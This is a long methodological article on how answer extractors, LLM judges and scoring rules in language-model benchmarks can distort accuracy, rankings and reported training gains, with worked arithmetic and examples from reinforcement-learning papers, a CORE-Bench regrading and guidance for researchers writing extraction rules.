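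Hiding the question as well makes it much harder for the reader to work out the answer itself. On multiple-choice tests the reader still needs the options, since a reply may give an option's text without its letter. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a second version of their judge without the question. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice and stayed at 93.9% on mathematics. On passage tasks it fell from 89.2% to 84.2%, presumably because whether two phrases are equivalent often depends on the question. There seems to be little reason to show a trained judge the question for multiple choice and mathematics. Nobody has run the same comparison on the extractors described here, all of which see the question.

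Evaluators should also fix the exact version of the reader and report it. Vitabile and colleagues re-scored one small model's stored MMLU replies with three extractors:

| Extractor | Valid answers | Accuracy, all replies | Accuracy, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2-32B | 62.48% | 15.16% | 24.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.85% | 16.00% | 21.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.50% | 16.27% | 22.4% |

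The share of valid answers varied by 11 points across the three extractors, but accuracy over all replies varied by only 1.1 points. CompassJudger gives the lowest accuracy if invalid answers count as wrong and the highest if the scorer drops them (the last column divides accuracy by the share of valid answers). On replies from a model that nearly always gave a clear answer, the extractors differed by at most 1.3 points on either measure.

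Two reader models with almost the same overall accuracy can produce very different scores for the same model. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the larger and smaller versions of xFinder both gave Llama3-8B-Instruct 97.8%, but InternLM2-1.8B scored 59.4% with the larger version and 45.6% with the smaller one. The larger version may have identified the answers in the replies more accurately, or it may have done some of the arithmetic itself.

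### Checking the reader against people

Comparing the reader with a second model can show that the choice of reader matters, but not that either reader is right. When a reply contains no answer, both models may solve the question themselves, and they will often agree because both solved it correctly. Vitabile and colleagues compared their extractor only with other models. To check their common harness, Berriche and colleagues also had people review some of the marks.

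*xFinder* and *Right Answer, Wrong Score* tested the reader directly against human labels. *BERT-as-a-Judge* tested Nemotron instead, so the encoder's agreement with people is an estimate. The paper's 3,212 human labels are enough to measure Nemotron's overall agreement to within about half a point. But they average only about six for each of the 540 combinations of 36 models and 15 tasks, so the check could miss a reader that fails badly on one model's replies to one task.

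An evaluator comparing a few models on one benchmark needs a different sample, with enough replies from each model to estimate false rejections and false acceptances separately for each. Some replies should be unfinished or contradictory, because readers fail most often on those. The people labelling the replies should not see the reference or the reader's output before they decide. Artificial replies without an answer are also a useful test, and they need no labelling because the correct output is already known.

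### Choosing between a reader and a fixed rule

Time and money are no longer strong arguments against using a model. The 210-million-parameter encoder takes about 0.2 seconds per reply on a laptop processor, so it could mark all 1,319 GSM8K answers in under five minutes. In 2024 Yu and colleagues paid $5.06 to have GPT-4 extract 800 answers, and put the cost of the small xFinder at $0.02. A large judge still costs more, particularly if it writes out its reasoning, and doing so did not improve its accuracy in the comparison above.

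A better argument for fixed rules is that they avoid drift. A regular expression gives the same result years later, and anyone can read it to see why it rejected an answer. A company that hosts a model may change or withdraw it, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores exactly. Using an open-weight reader and storing a copy of its weights avoids most of this problem, though its individual decisions are still harder to explain.

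The trained judge is less biased between models than the fixed rule, at least on multiple choice. On MMLU, the fixed rule in *BERT-as-a-Judge* agreed with Nemotron on 55.1% to 99.1% of replies, depending on which model wrote them. For the trained encoder, the range was 95.2% to 99.5%. Errors distort a comparison less when their rate is similar for every model than when they fall almost entirely on a few. However, language models that read the answer can also have uneven error rates, as the AIME results for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 show.

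A fixed rule is better when the models being tested reliably follow a simple format, since it agrees with people about as well as a trained extractor does and can't answer the question itself. For free-form replies, a language model usually identifies the answer more accurately. If a fixed rule can compare the extracted answer with the reference, as it can for letters and most numbers, an extractor that can report a missing or conflicting answer is safer than a judge. A judge makes more sense when the answer is a phrase that can be correctly worded in many ways.

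## How the scorer can decide which model or method looks better

Scoring every model with the same code is fair only if the code makes errors at about the same rate on every model's answers. If one model usually writes its answer where the extractor searches and another writes it somewhere else, the extractor will miss many more of the second model's correct answers, even if both models are equally accurate.

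### Equal ability, unequal scores

Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly, and the scorer accepts 2% of the wrong answers from each. It rejects 2% of the first model's correct answers and 12% of the second's, perhaps because the second often writes out the option instead of giving its letter. Their measured accuracies are then:

first model: 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 78.8%

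second model: 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 70.8%

The eight-point gap comes entirely from the scorer. It equals the true accuracy multiplied by the difference between the two false-rejection rates, so the same difference in rates produces a larger gap for strong models than for weak ones.

Unequal error rates can also reverse the ranking of two models. A third model with a true accuracy of 75% and a false-rejection rate of 2% would score 74.0%. It would appear 3.2 points better than the second model, although its true accuracy is five points lower.

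Real scorers can make errors at least this uneven, as the fixed rule in *BERT-as-a-Judge* did on MMLU. Uneven errors also help explain why rankings changed in the cybersecurity audit and when Hugging Face adopted Math-Verify.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing one model before and after training. If training changes how the model writes its answers, the false-rejection rate changes, and the score can rise or fall with no change in ability.

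### Three scorers on the same Qwen3 replies

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post on a researcher's own website, gives a clear example. It grew out of work on CRISP, a method that trains reasoning models to write shorter replies. Two scorers had produced scores about 20 points apart on the same replies from Qwen3 models that had not yet had this training.

The replies came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with eight replies per problem. The prompt asked the model to end with a line consisting of "Answer:" and the answer. Qwen3's original training had taught it to box its answers, so it often wrote a box and left out the requested line. The post compares three scorers:

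- Scorer A looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters, applies a fixed list of string edits and requires an exact match.
- Scorer B does the same, but uses the boxed answer if it finds no "Answer:" line.
- Scorer C is Math-Verify, which has its own extraction rules and compares answers symbolically.

| Model and test | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
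| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

Which model looks better on MATH-500 depends on the scorer. The larger model leads by 16.5 points under scorer A, but the smaller one leads by 6.4 points under B and 1.8 under C.

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the post attributes 59.60 points of the 77.8-point gap between Scorers A and C to extraction (A to B) and the other 18.20 to symbolic equivalence (B to C). For example, when the reference is 1/2, Scorer B rejects a boxed 0.5 but Scorer C accepts it.

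The split is approximate because moving from B to C changes both the extraction rules and the comparison. The AIME results suggest that the comparison matters more. AIME answers are whole numbers, so symbolic comparison can make little difference, and Scorer C adds only 1.3 to 3.3 points on them. The split also depends on the order of the changes, since symbolic comparison would have added much less to Scorer A, which found no answer in most of the replies.

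Scorer C's 96.35% may also be slightly too high, since the post reports no hand-marked sample. One of the post's examples of a correctly recovered answer has the reference (x − 1)² and the reply x² − 2x + 1. The two are equal, but if the problem asked for the factorised form, the scorer was wrong to accept the reply.

### The same scorers after training

CRISP trains a model to write as it does when told to be concise. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B's average reply on MATH-500 had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The model also used simpler notation and wrote the "Answer:" line far more often.

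| Model | Scorer | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | A | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | B | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | C | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.5 |

Depending on the scorer, CRISP looks like a huge improvement, a modest one or a slight setback.

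The 66.4-point rise under Scorer A is the sum of three changes. Before training, reading boxes as well as "Answer:" lines raised Qwen3-8B's score by 59.6 points. After training, it added only 0.7, so 58.9 points of the rise came from the model putting more of its answers on "Answer:" lines. The gap between Scorers B and C shrank from 18.2 points to 7.3, probably because the trained model writes 1/2 where it used to write `\dfrac{1}{2}` in brackets. This added another 10.9 points. The 3.4-point fall under Scorer C offset part of these gains. The post attributes Scorer A's rise to the simpler notation, but its figures suggest that the "Answer:" line mattered much more.

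The fall under Scorer C is also partly due to format. The trained model often gives its answer after "Answer:" without a box, and by default Math-Verify extracts such an answer only if it is a number or an arithmetic expression. It misses "Answer: Evelyn" and "Answer: north".

The post therefore proposes Scorer D, which runs Math-Verify twice. The first pass reads the unchanged reply. The second reads only the text after "Answer:", wrapped in `\boxed{}`. The reply counts as correct if the answer from either pass matches the reference.

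Scorer D accepted another 129 of the trained Qwen3-8B's 4,000 replies and another 219 of the trained Qwen3-14B's, raising their scores to 96.2% and 96.5%. Before training, Scorer D's scores were at most 0.73 points higher than Scorer C's, so the smaller model lost less than one point from training and the larger one gained between one and two. On this evidence, CRISP shortened the replies with almost no loss of accuracy. But Scorer D checks each reply twice and needs only one correct answer, so it accepts a reply with a correct box and a wrong "Answer:" line. The post does not report how often this happened.

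The post advises researchers to use the same scorer for the model before and after training. This is necessary but not enough. Every row of the table uses a single scorer throughout, yet training appears to help in some rows and not in others.

### Seven reinforcement-learning papers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Several papers in 2025 reported large gains in mathematics from surprisingly weak rewards. *Spurious Rewards* gave rewards at random or for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained on a single problem. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded the model's confidence in its own output.

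Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) examined seven of these papers. It argued that most of them reported a score for the model before training that was well below its official or standardised score, so part of the reported gain only made up for the low baseline. The standardised scores came from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which evaluated many models with the same set-up.

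The table makes this comparison on MATH-500 for two of the seven papers.

| Training and model | Paper's baseline | Standardised baseline | Paper's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% |
| Correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.2% |
| One problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 64.3% | 79.2% |
| One problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 51.7% | 72.8% |
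| One problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.0% | 84.9% | 80.0% |
| One problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2% | 3.3% | 43.6% |

All the baselines except the last are 13 to 16 points below the standardised ones. The DeepSeek model's score after training is lower than its standardised score before training, which is the most serious criticism in the essay. A tight token limit may explain the lower score. Hochlehnert and colleagues let the model write up to 32,768 tokens and found that shorter limits lowered its scores sharply.

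In a summary of *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research subtracted roughly 15 points from each reported gain. Subtracting the exact shortfall of 14.9 points leaves a gain of 6.5 points instead of 21.4 for random rewards, 13.9 instead of 28.8 for correct rewards, and 1.5 instead of 16.4 for rewards given just for boxing an answer.

This subtraction compares the baseline's score from one evaluation with the trained model's score from another. If the better evaluation had also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the original gain would be unchanged. Checking this would require the trained models or their stored replies, and Chandak and colleagues call on researchers to release both.

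There is indirect evidence that trained models benefit less from the better evaluation. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 76.5% to 79.4%. The criticised papers report about the same scores for their best versions of this model, so they probably didn't underestimate their trained models by much. The three scores are also 12 to 15 points above the standardised baseline, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning improves this model's results, but by about half as much as the papers claimed.

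### Was parsing to blame?

Chandak and colleagues list several possible causes of the low baselines: wrong answer formats, poor parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short token limits and a lack of worked examples. They call their diagnosis of each paper a guess and do not estimate how much each cause contributed. In *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes summarises the essay as attributing the low baselines to answer format in the two papers named above that reward confidence, and to temperature in three others.

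Parsing explains almost none of the low baseline in the single-problem paper. Wang and colleagues had a second model, QwQ-32B, check whether each reply contained the correct answer, boxed or not. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% with the rule-based scorer and 35.8% with the judge. Near the end of training, it scored 74.0% and 74.6%, respectively. A better extractor would therefore have changed little, and the low baseline must come from how the model produced its replies, for example from the prompt or the sampling settings.

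Format still played a large part in the gain. Wang and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded any reply from which the scorer could extract an answer, right or wrong. This raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the reward required a correct answer. The share of replies with a box rose from 60% to 96%. The judge had found few correct answers outside boxes at the start, so the format reward must have changed what the model wrote as well as where it put the answer. It may have taught the model to finish with a definite answer instead of continuing to write.

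The team concluded from this test, reported in its own paper, that format correction accounts for much but not all of the gain, since the correctness reward added 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 points on average over six benchmarks.

Prompts alone can also have large effects. When Wang and colleagues put their training problem in the prompt as a worked example, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 59.0%, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.4%. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one prompted this way. Both trained models did, but the larger one by only 3.8 points.

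*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, responds to the criticism of the baseline in *Spurious Rewards*. It reports that the original results hold under several prompts, and that baselines differ between papers because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to the prompt. A prompt of meaningless LaTeX filler text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The reply is fair, because a low baseline need not be a mistake. But the result also supports the essay's main point that much of the gain is available without training.

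Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise found that the prompt matters. Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematical prompt in their own chat template, and worse without the template. Their evidence on answer matching is thinner. They compared two evaluation programs on AIME 2024. One model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That 4.5-point gap is little more than one of the test's 30 questions, and it may reflect differences in the programs' prompts or inference software as well as in extraction. They recommend a scorer that recognises equivalent answers, but did not measure how much it changes the results.

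Some explanations of the surprising gains do not involve evaluation. *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to a feature of the training algorithm that reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) argues that Qwen2.5 had probably seen some of the test problems during its original training. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the unusual methods work only on tasks where the model is already strong, while standard reinforcement learning also works on harder tasks.

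### When the scorer also gives the reward

Training on mathematics often uses a scorer to set the reward. A correct answer in the wrong format gets no reward, so the model learns the format along with anything it learns about mathematics. If researchers test the model with the same scorer, both kinds of learning raise the score.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, separated the two by re-scoring GSM8K replies from before and after training. Their strict scorer, like the training reward, required `####` before the answer. The lenient scorer used the last number if it found no marked answer. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

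| Model | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +64.3 | +4.6 | +3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +31.3 | +5.2 | +4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B (one of three runs) | +19.8 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +13.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.1% under the strict scorer before training, mainly because it rarely used the marker. Rewording the prompt raised that score to 54.4% and reduced the gain from training to 20.1 points.

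Chang and colleagues also removed the marker requirement from the reward. When they scored each version by its own reward rule, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained an average of 7.3 points without the requirement, versus 62.7 points with it.

People who read a sample of the replies confirmed that the strict scorer exaggerated the gain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, at least 33.9 points of the measured gain, more than half of it, did not come from better answers. The sample was too small to show whether the answers had improved at all.

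A model that learns an answer format while training on one subject can also appear to improve at another. Lyu compared four models trained on mathematics with the models they started from, all with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points on the same replies with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer, with or without a box. A change of format therefore accounted for 82% of the apparent gain. In a slightly larger group of models, 26.6% of the replies with a readable answer contained a box before training, and 58.3% did afterward.

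On the ARC-Challenge replies from one pair of models, the four public extractors gave gains of 30.6, 30.6, 1.0 and −1.8 points. The first two extract only boxed answers. The third also extracts letters from the text, and it found some of the untrained model's answers that Lyu's own extractor missed. The fourth looks for an "Answer:" line, which the prompt did not ask for.

Lyu used new prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks they weren't written for, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result. When language models read a sample of the replies instead, the share was 77%. The share was only 2% for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, in which the untrained model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. One pair can't show whether size, the training method or the starting model caused the difference.

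Other experiments suggest that models learn the expected format early in training. In the five-hour reinforcement learning stage of *Singularity-Bench* (2026), rewards rose mainly for models that did not yet use that format. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that short training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's use of the required answer tags from 9.2% to 53.3%, and its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy measured without regard to format changed much less.

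They then took the untrained model and artificially strengthened the internal features that training had amplified, most of which relate to formatting. This alone gave a strict accuracy of 19.2%. But another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy without regard to format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the answers.

Training a model to use one answer format can lower its score when the scorer expects another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to put them after the marker `####` instead. Before training, 95% of its replies had a number after the marker. That share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth. A scorer that requires the marker would show a steep decline in mathematics, but scores from Math-Verify, which can parse both formats, showed almost none.

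A method's developers can check for this by testing it in more than one format. *R³L* (2026) tested its new form of reinforcement learning with boxes and with answer tags. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with this method on a different set of problems, scored 78.8% on GSM8K with boxes and 72.1% with tags. With a standard method, it scored 57.6% and 47.4%. The format changed the scores by up to about ten points, but the new method scored higher in both formats. The two formats needed different prompts, so the test compared new replies rather than re-scoring the same ones.

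## Tuning the post-processing on the test set

Researchers often write or revise an extractor after seeing some of the scores. Suppose a model scores 62% where they expected about 75%. They read the replies marked wrong, find correct answers in bold type or followed by a unit, add a rule for each format, and rescore the stored replies. They stop when the remaining failures look like real mistakes, or when the score looks about right.

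Reading replies is the best way to find out how models write their answers. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, developed the extractor for their arithmetic benchmark by analysing more than 5,000 responses, and report a success rate of 98.7%. The extractor looks first for boxed answers, then for phrases such as "The answer is", then for code blocks, and finally applies task-specific rules. But someone looking for the cause of a low score will mostly read replies marked wrong, where every scoring error lowers the score.

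The scorer in the opening section's example rejected 80 of a model's 800 correct answers and accepted 4 of its 200 wrong ones. On average, a researcher would find about 29 scoring errors by reading 100 of the 276 failures, but only about 0.5 by reading 100 of the 724 accepted replies. Fixing errors among the failures raises the score and fixing errors among the accepted replies lowers it, so a researcher with only a few hours to check replies will find almost only errors whose correction raises the score.

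### Correct repairs that favour one method

Suppose two methods each have a true accuracy of 80%. The scorer never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 8% of each method's correct answers, so both score 73.6%. The developers of the first method read its failures and add rules that cut its false-rejection rate to 1%. The second method's correct answers are rejected for other reasons, and nobody reads those replies.

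first method: 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2%

second method: 0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6%

The first method now leads by 5.6 points. The 56 additional answers per 1,000 questions that are now marked correct really are correct, so its new score is closer to its true accuracy. But the comparison between the two methods is less accurate than before the repairs, when both scores were too low by the same amount. The second method would need a true accuracy of 86.1% to match the first method's score.

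Running the same code on both methods doesn't make the comparison fair, because the new rules fit only the first method's output style. Baselines are the most likely to lack such rules, since a researcher has little reason to investigate a rival's low score. Some of the low baselines in reinforcement-learning papers went unnoticed for this reason. ArcheType's developers spent up to two hours per dataset on rules, and DoDuo almost certainly never got equivalent ones.

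### Choosing the best of twenty rules

Tuning can also raise a score when the new rule is no better than the old one. Suppose a researcher tries twenty variants of an extractor on 1,000 stored replies. Some variants take the first boxed answer, some take the last, and some search a longer stretch of text. Each variant changes the marks of 40 replies, and each mark is equally likely to change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

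On average, a variant doesn't change the score. But the sum of 40 random one-mark gains and losses has a standard deviation of √40 = 6.3 marks, or 0.63 percentage points, so some variants will raise the score by chance. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the best of twenty variants therefore adds about 0.63 × 1.87 = 1.2 points to the test score, though the same variant would on average add nothing on new questions.

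This calculation assumes that the variants' effects are independent. Real variants often share most of their code and change the same replies in the same direction, so picking the best of twenty yields a smaller chance gain than it would if they were independent. If every pair of variants has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Variants tried | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
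|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

The gain is larger if the researcher picks the variant that gives the widest lead over a baseline. If the variants affect the two models independently, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.89 points, and picking the best of twenty variants adds 1.7 points to it. The researcher then uses the same scorer for both models, but chose it because it favours one of them.

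The gain in score is larger still if the researcher combines rules. Suppose the twenty changes affect different replies, and the researcher tests them one at a time and keeps each one that raises the score. The researcher will keep about ten, which together add about 5 points, even though none of them makes the extractor more accurate on average. This is closer to how people usually build extractors than choosing one variant from a fixed list.

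Choosing the best post-processing variant on the test set inflates scores much more when the test is small. On a 30-question test such as AIME, if each of twenty independent variants changes four marks at random, the best one gains 3.4 questions on average, or more than 11 percentage points.

Most real repairs do better than random changes, so these figures describe only the part of a gain that comes from luck. A rule that recovers 50 correct answers and loses none is an improvement no matter how many other rules the researcher tried. The figures matter most when the variants differ by a point or two and the score is the only reason to prefer one.

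### Evidence on reused test sets

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem for longer in the tuning of models themselves. They normally set aside a test set, also called a holdout, to estimate how well a model will do on new data. The estimate is unbiased if they use the set only once. If they change the model in response to the result and test again, the model starts to fit the quirks of that set.

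Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much tuning on a holdout set can inflate accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier can be expected to beat 50% on new examples with random labels.

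Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout. It compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the holdout value with random noise added. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the overfitting.

In the worst case, someone sees the scores of all earlier models before designing the *i*-th. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), this can raise the *i*-th model's accuracy on a test of *N* items by an amount that grows as √(*i*/*N*). For 20 models and 1,000 items, that expression is 0.14, or 14 points before multiplying by a constant factor. The gain from choosing from a list fixed in advance grows far more slowly, as the first column of the table above shows.

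Actual benchmarks have held up better than this. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image-classification benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If years of tuning had mostly fitted quirks of the old test sets, later models' gains should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

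Evidence of overfitting on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions, also weakened. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that competitors there frequently overfit the public leaderboard. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a later study compared results in about a hundred competitions with results on fresh data from the same source and found little sign of overfitting. Overfitting does occur when software tunes a model's settings automatically, though *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found none in about 60% of runs.

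Several things may explain why the worst case is rare. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity of the models people test, which has the same effect as correlation in the table. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels.

### What carries over to extractors

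The selection arithmetic carries over directly because it applies to any choice made by looking at scores. The effect of the number of labels probably carries over too, because careless rules accept more wrong answers when there are few possible answers.

The 63% doesn't indicate how large the effect would be for post-processing rules. Dwork and colleagues' analyst had 10,000 random attributes to choose from, while a rule writer may try a few dozen rules, each affecting only the replies that match it. But the rule writer has more information than the theory usually allows. Thresholdout works by restricting what the analyst learns about the holdout, so it can't protect a test set when the analyst can read the replies and reference answers.

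The reassuring results on images apply least to extractor tuning, because image classifiers of this kind choose directly among fixed labels and have no extractor to tune. More importantly, a new test set would not reveal that an extractor had been repaired for only one method. In the first example, new questions would again give 79.2% and 73.6%, because the extractor would still fit one method's style better than the other's. The two methods would keep the same order, but that order wouldn't reflect their ability.

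*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) observes that tuning a model's settings on the test set is common, and that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison this way. Tuning all the models equally should cancel at least part of the advantage any one of them gains. But researchers seem unlikely to put equal effort into each model's extraction rules unless someone plans for it.

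None of these studies looked at extractors. Verma, Lyu and the cybersecurity audit did, but they measured how much scores differ between extractors, not how much of a score comes from tuning one on the test set. The two worked examples show what could happen under stated assumptions, and we can't tell from this evidence how large the bias usually is.

To estimate how much of a gain comes from fitting the rules to particular replies, a researcher could split the stored replies by question, write the rules on one half, freeze them and score both halves. If the rules add 6 points on the first half and 4 on the second, about 2 points probably came from that fitting. Measuring one-sided repair, where the rules are fixed for one method's replies but not another's, takes more work because someone has to mark a sample of each method's replies by hand and compare the false-rejection rates.

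### LLM hacking in text annotation

The experiment closest to deliberate tuning comes from social science, where researchers now use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

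For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. When there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. The paper uses the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from such choices, whether or not the researcher intended them. Even with the most capable models tested, a configuration picked without looking at the results led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

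The number of combinations helps explain the 94.4%. Each task had at least 90, and if each combination had an independent 5% chance of producing a false result, at least one would do so 99% of the time. Benchmarks carry the same risk, because a researcher with enough defensible options can usually find one that gives the desired answer, and readers who see only that option have no way to know it was chosen for its result.

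Baumann and colleagues list the mapping of outputs to labels among the choices a researcher makes, but they varied only models and prompts in their experiment. They matched labels with regular expressions throughout, so the figures don't show how much harm the mapping could do. Differences between prompts explained very little of the risk, and the same might be true of many small changes to an extractor.

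They recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried. The second recommendation applies directly to extractors, because a 1.2-point gain is weaker evidence if it came from the best of twenty rules than if it came from the only rule a researcher tried.

### Safeguards for writing rules

A research group that needs a new extractor can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

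1. Write the rules on replies to other questions. For GSM8K, the training questions would do, since the aim is to learn how the models phrase their answers. The sample should cover every model in the comparison. With 300 replies from a model, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a format that it uses 1% of the time.
2. Hide the reference answers and the models' names from the person writing the rules, as Molfese and colleagues did with the people who labelled their replies. The rule writer first records which answer each reply gives, if any, and only then writes rules to extract it. A distinctive style will still give some models away.
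3. Read accepted answers too. Because false acceptances are rare, a small random sample may contain none. It's more efficient to compare the marks before and after each new rule and read every reply whose mark changed, for every model. Tests should also include replies that mention an answer without choosing it.
4. Freeze the code before scoring the test set, and store its version number with each result.
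5. If a fault turns up later, correct it in the shared code and re-score the stored replies of every system, including the baselines. The correction stays even if it lowers the score of the researchers' own method.

Researchers can't do the last step if they copied the baseline score from a paper that didn't release its outputs. They then have to run the baseline again or compare both methods under the old scorer.

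The software for Srivastava and colleagues' benchmark generates new arithmetic problems from a random seed, which makes it especially easy to write post-processing rules on one set of problems and test them on another.

### A shared correction in SEPAL

*SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents a late correction of this kind. Its method has three pairs of language-model agents answer a question separately and then takes a majority vote. The paper compares this method with simpler ones, using five models and five benchmarks, including BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage.

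During development, the team noticed that its BoolQ rule was too narrow for replies that combined a letter with the answer, such as "A: Yes". They corrected the extractor that all the methods share and re-scored every stored reply the change affected. They didn't selectively rerun any model. Each results file records the version of the extractor that produced it, and the software will not combine SEPAL's three sets of answers if the versions differ. The software's tests also check that a passing "yes" or "no" in the reasoning doesn't count as an answer.

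This satisfies the last two safeguards fairly well, although the correction came after at least some scoring. It probably doesn't satisfy the first. BoolQ was not used in training, so the team presumably found the fault in replies to the benchmark itself.

Ren and colleagues don't give the scores from before the correction, so readers can't see which method gained most from it. However, SEPAL beat a single trained pair of agents by an average of 1.81 points across all five benchmarks and 1.75 points without BoolQ, so the corrected rule can't be responsible for much of SEPAL's advantage.

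### Regrading CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard gives an AI agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. In late 2025 the benchmark's developers raised one agent's score after checking its answers by hand.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted it, also reported several grading errors. After three days of checking, the team published a post on 3 December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, announcing that the score had risen from 78% to 95%. According to the post, the team regraded answers to eight tasks as correct and removed one task because its data had disappeared from the web. The percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before and 42 of 44 after, a net gain of seven. This would fit eight regraded tasks if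 the removed task had originally counted as a success.

One fault lay in how the scorer handled small numerical differences. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval,

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results and *t* is a constant, about 4.3 for three runs. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, *s* was zero and so was the width of the interval. The scorer then rejected an answer that differed only in a distant decimal place. Other tasks had more than one valid answer, and the scorer accepted only one.

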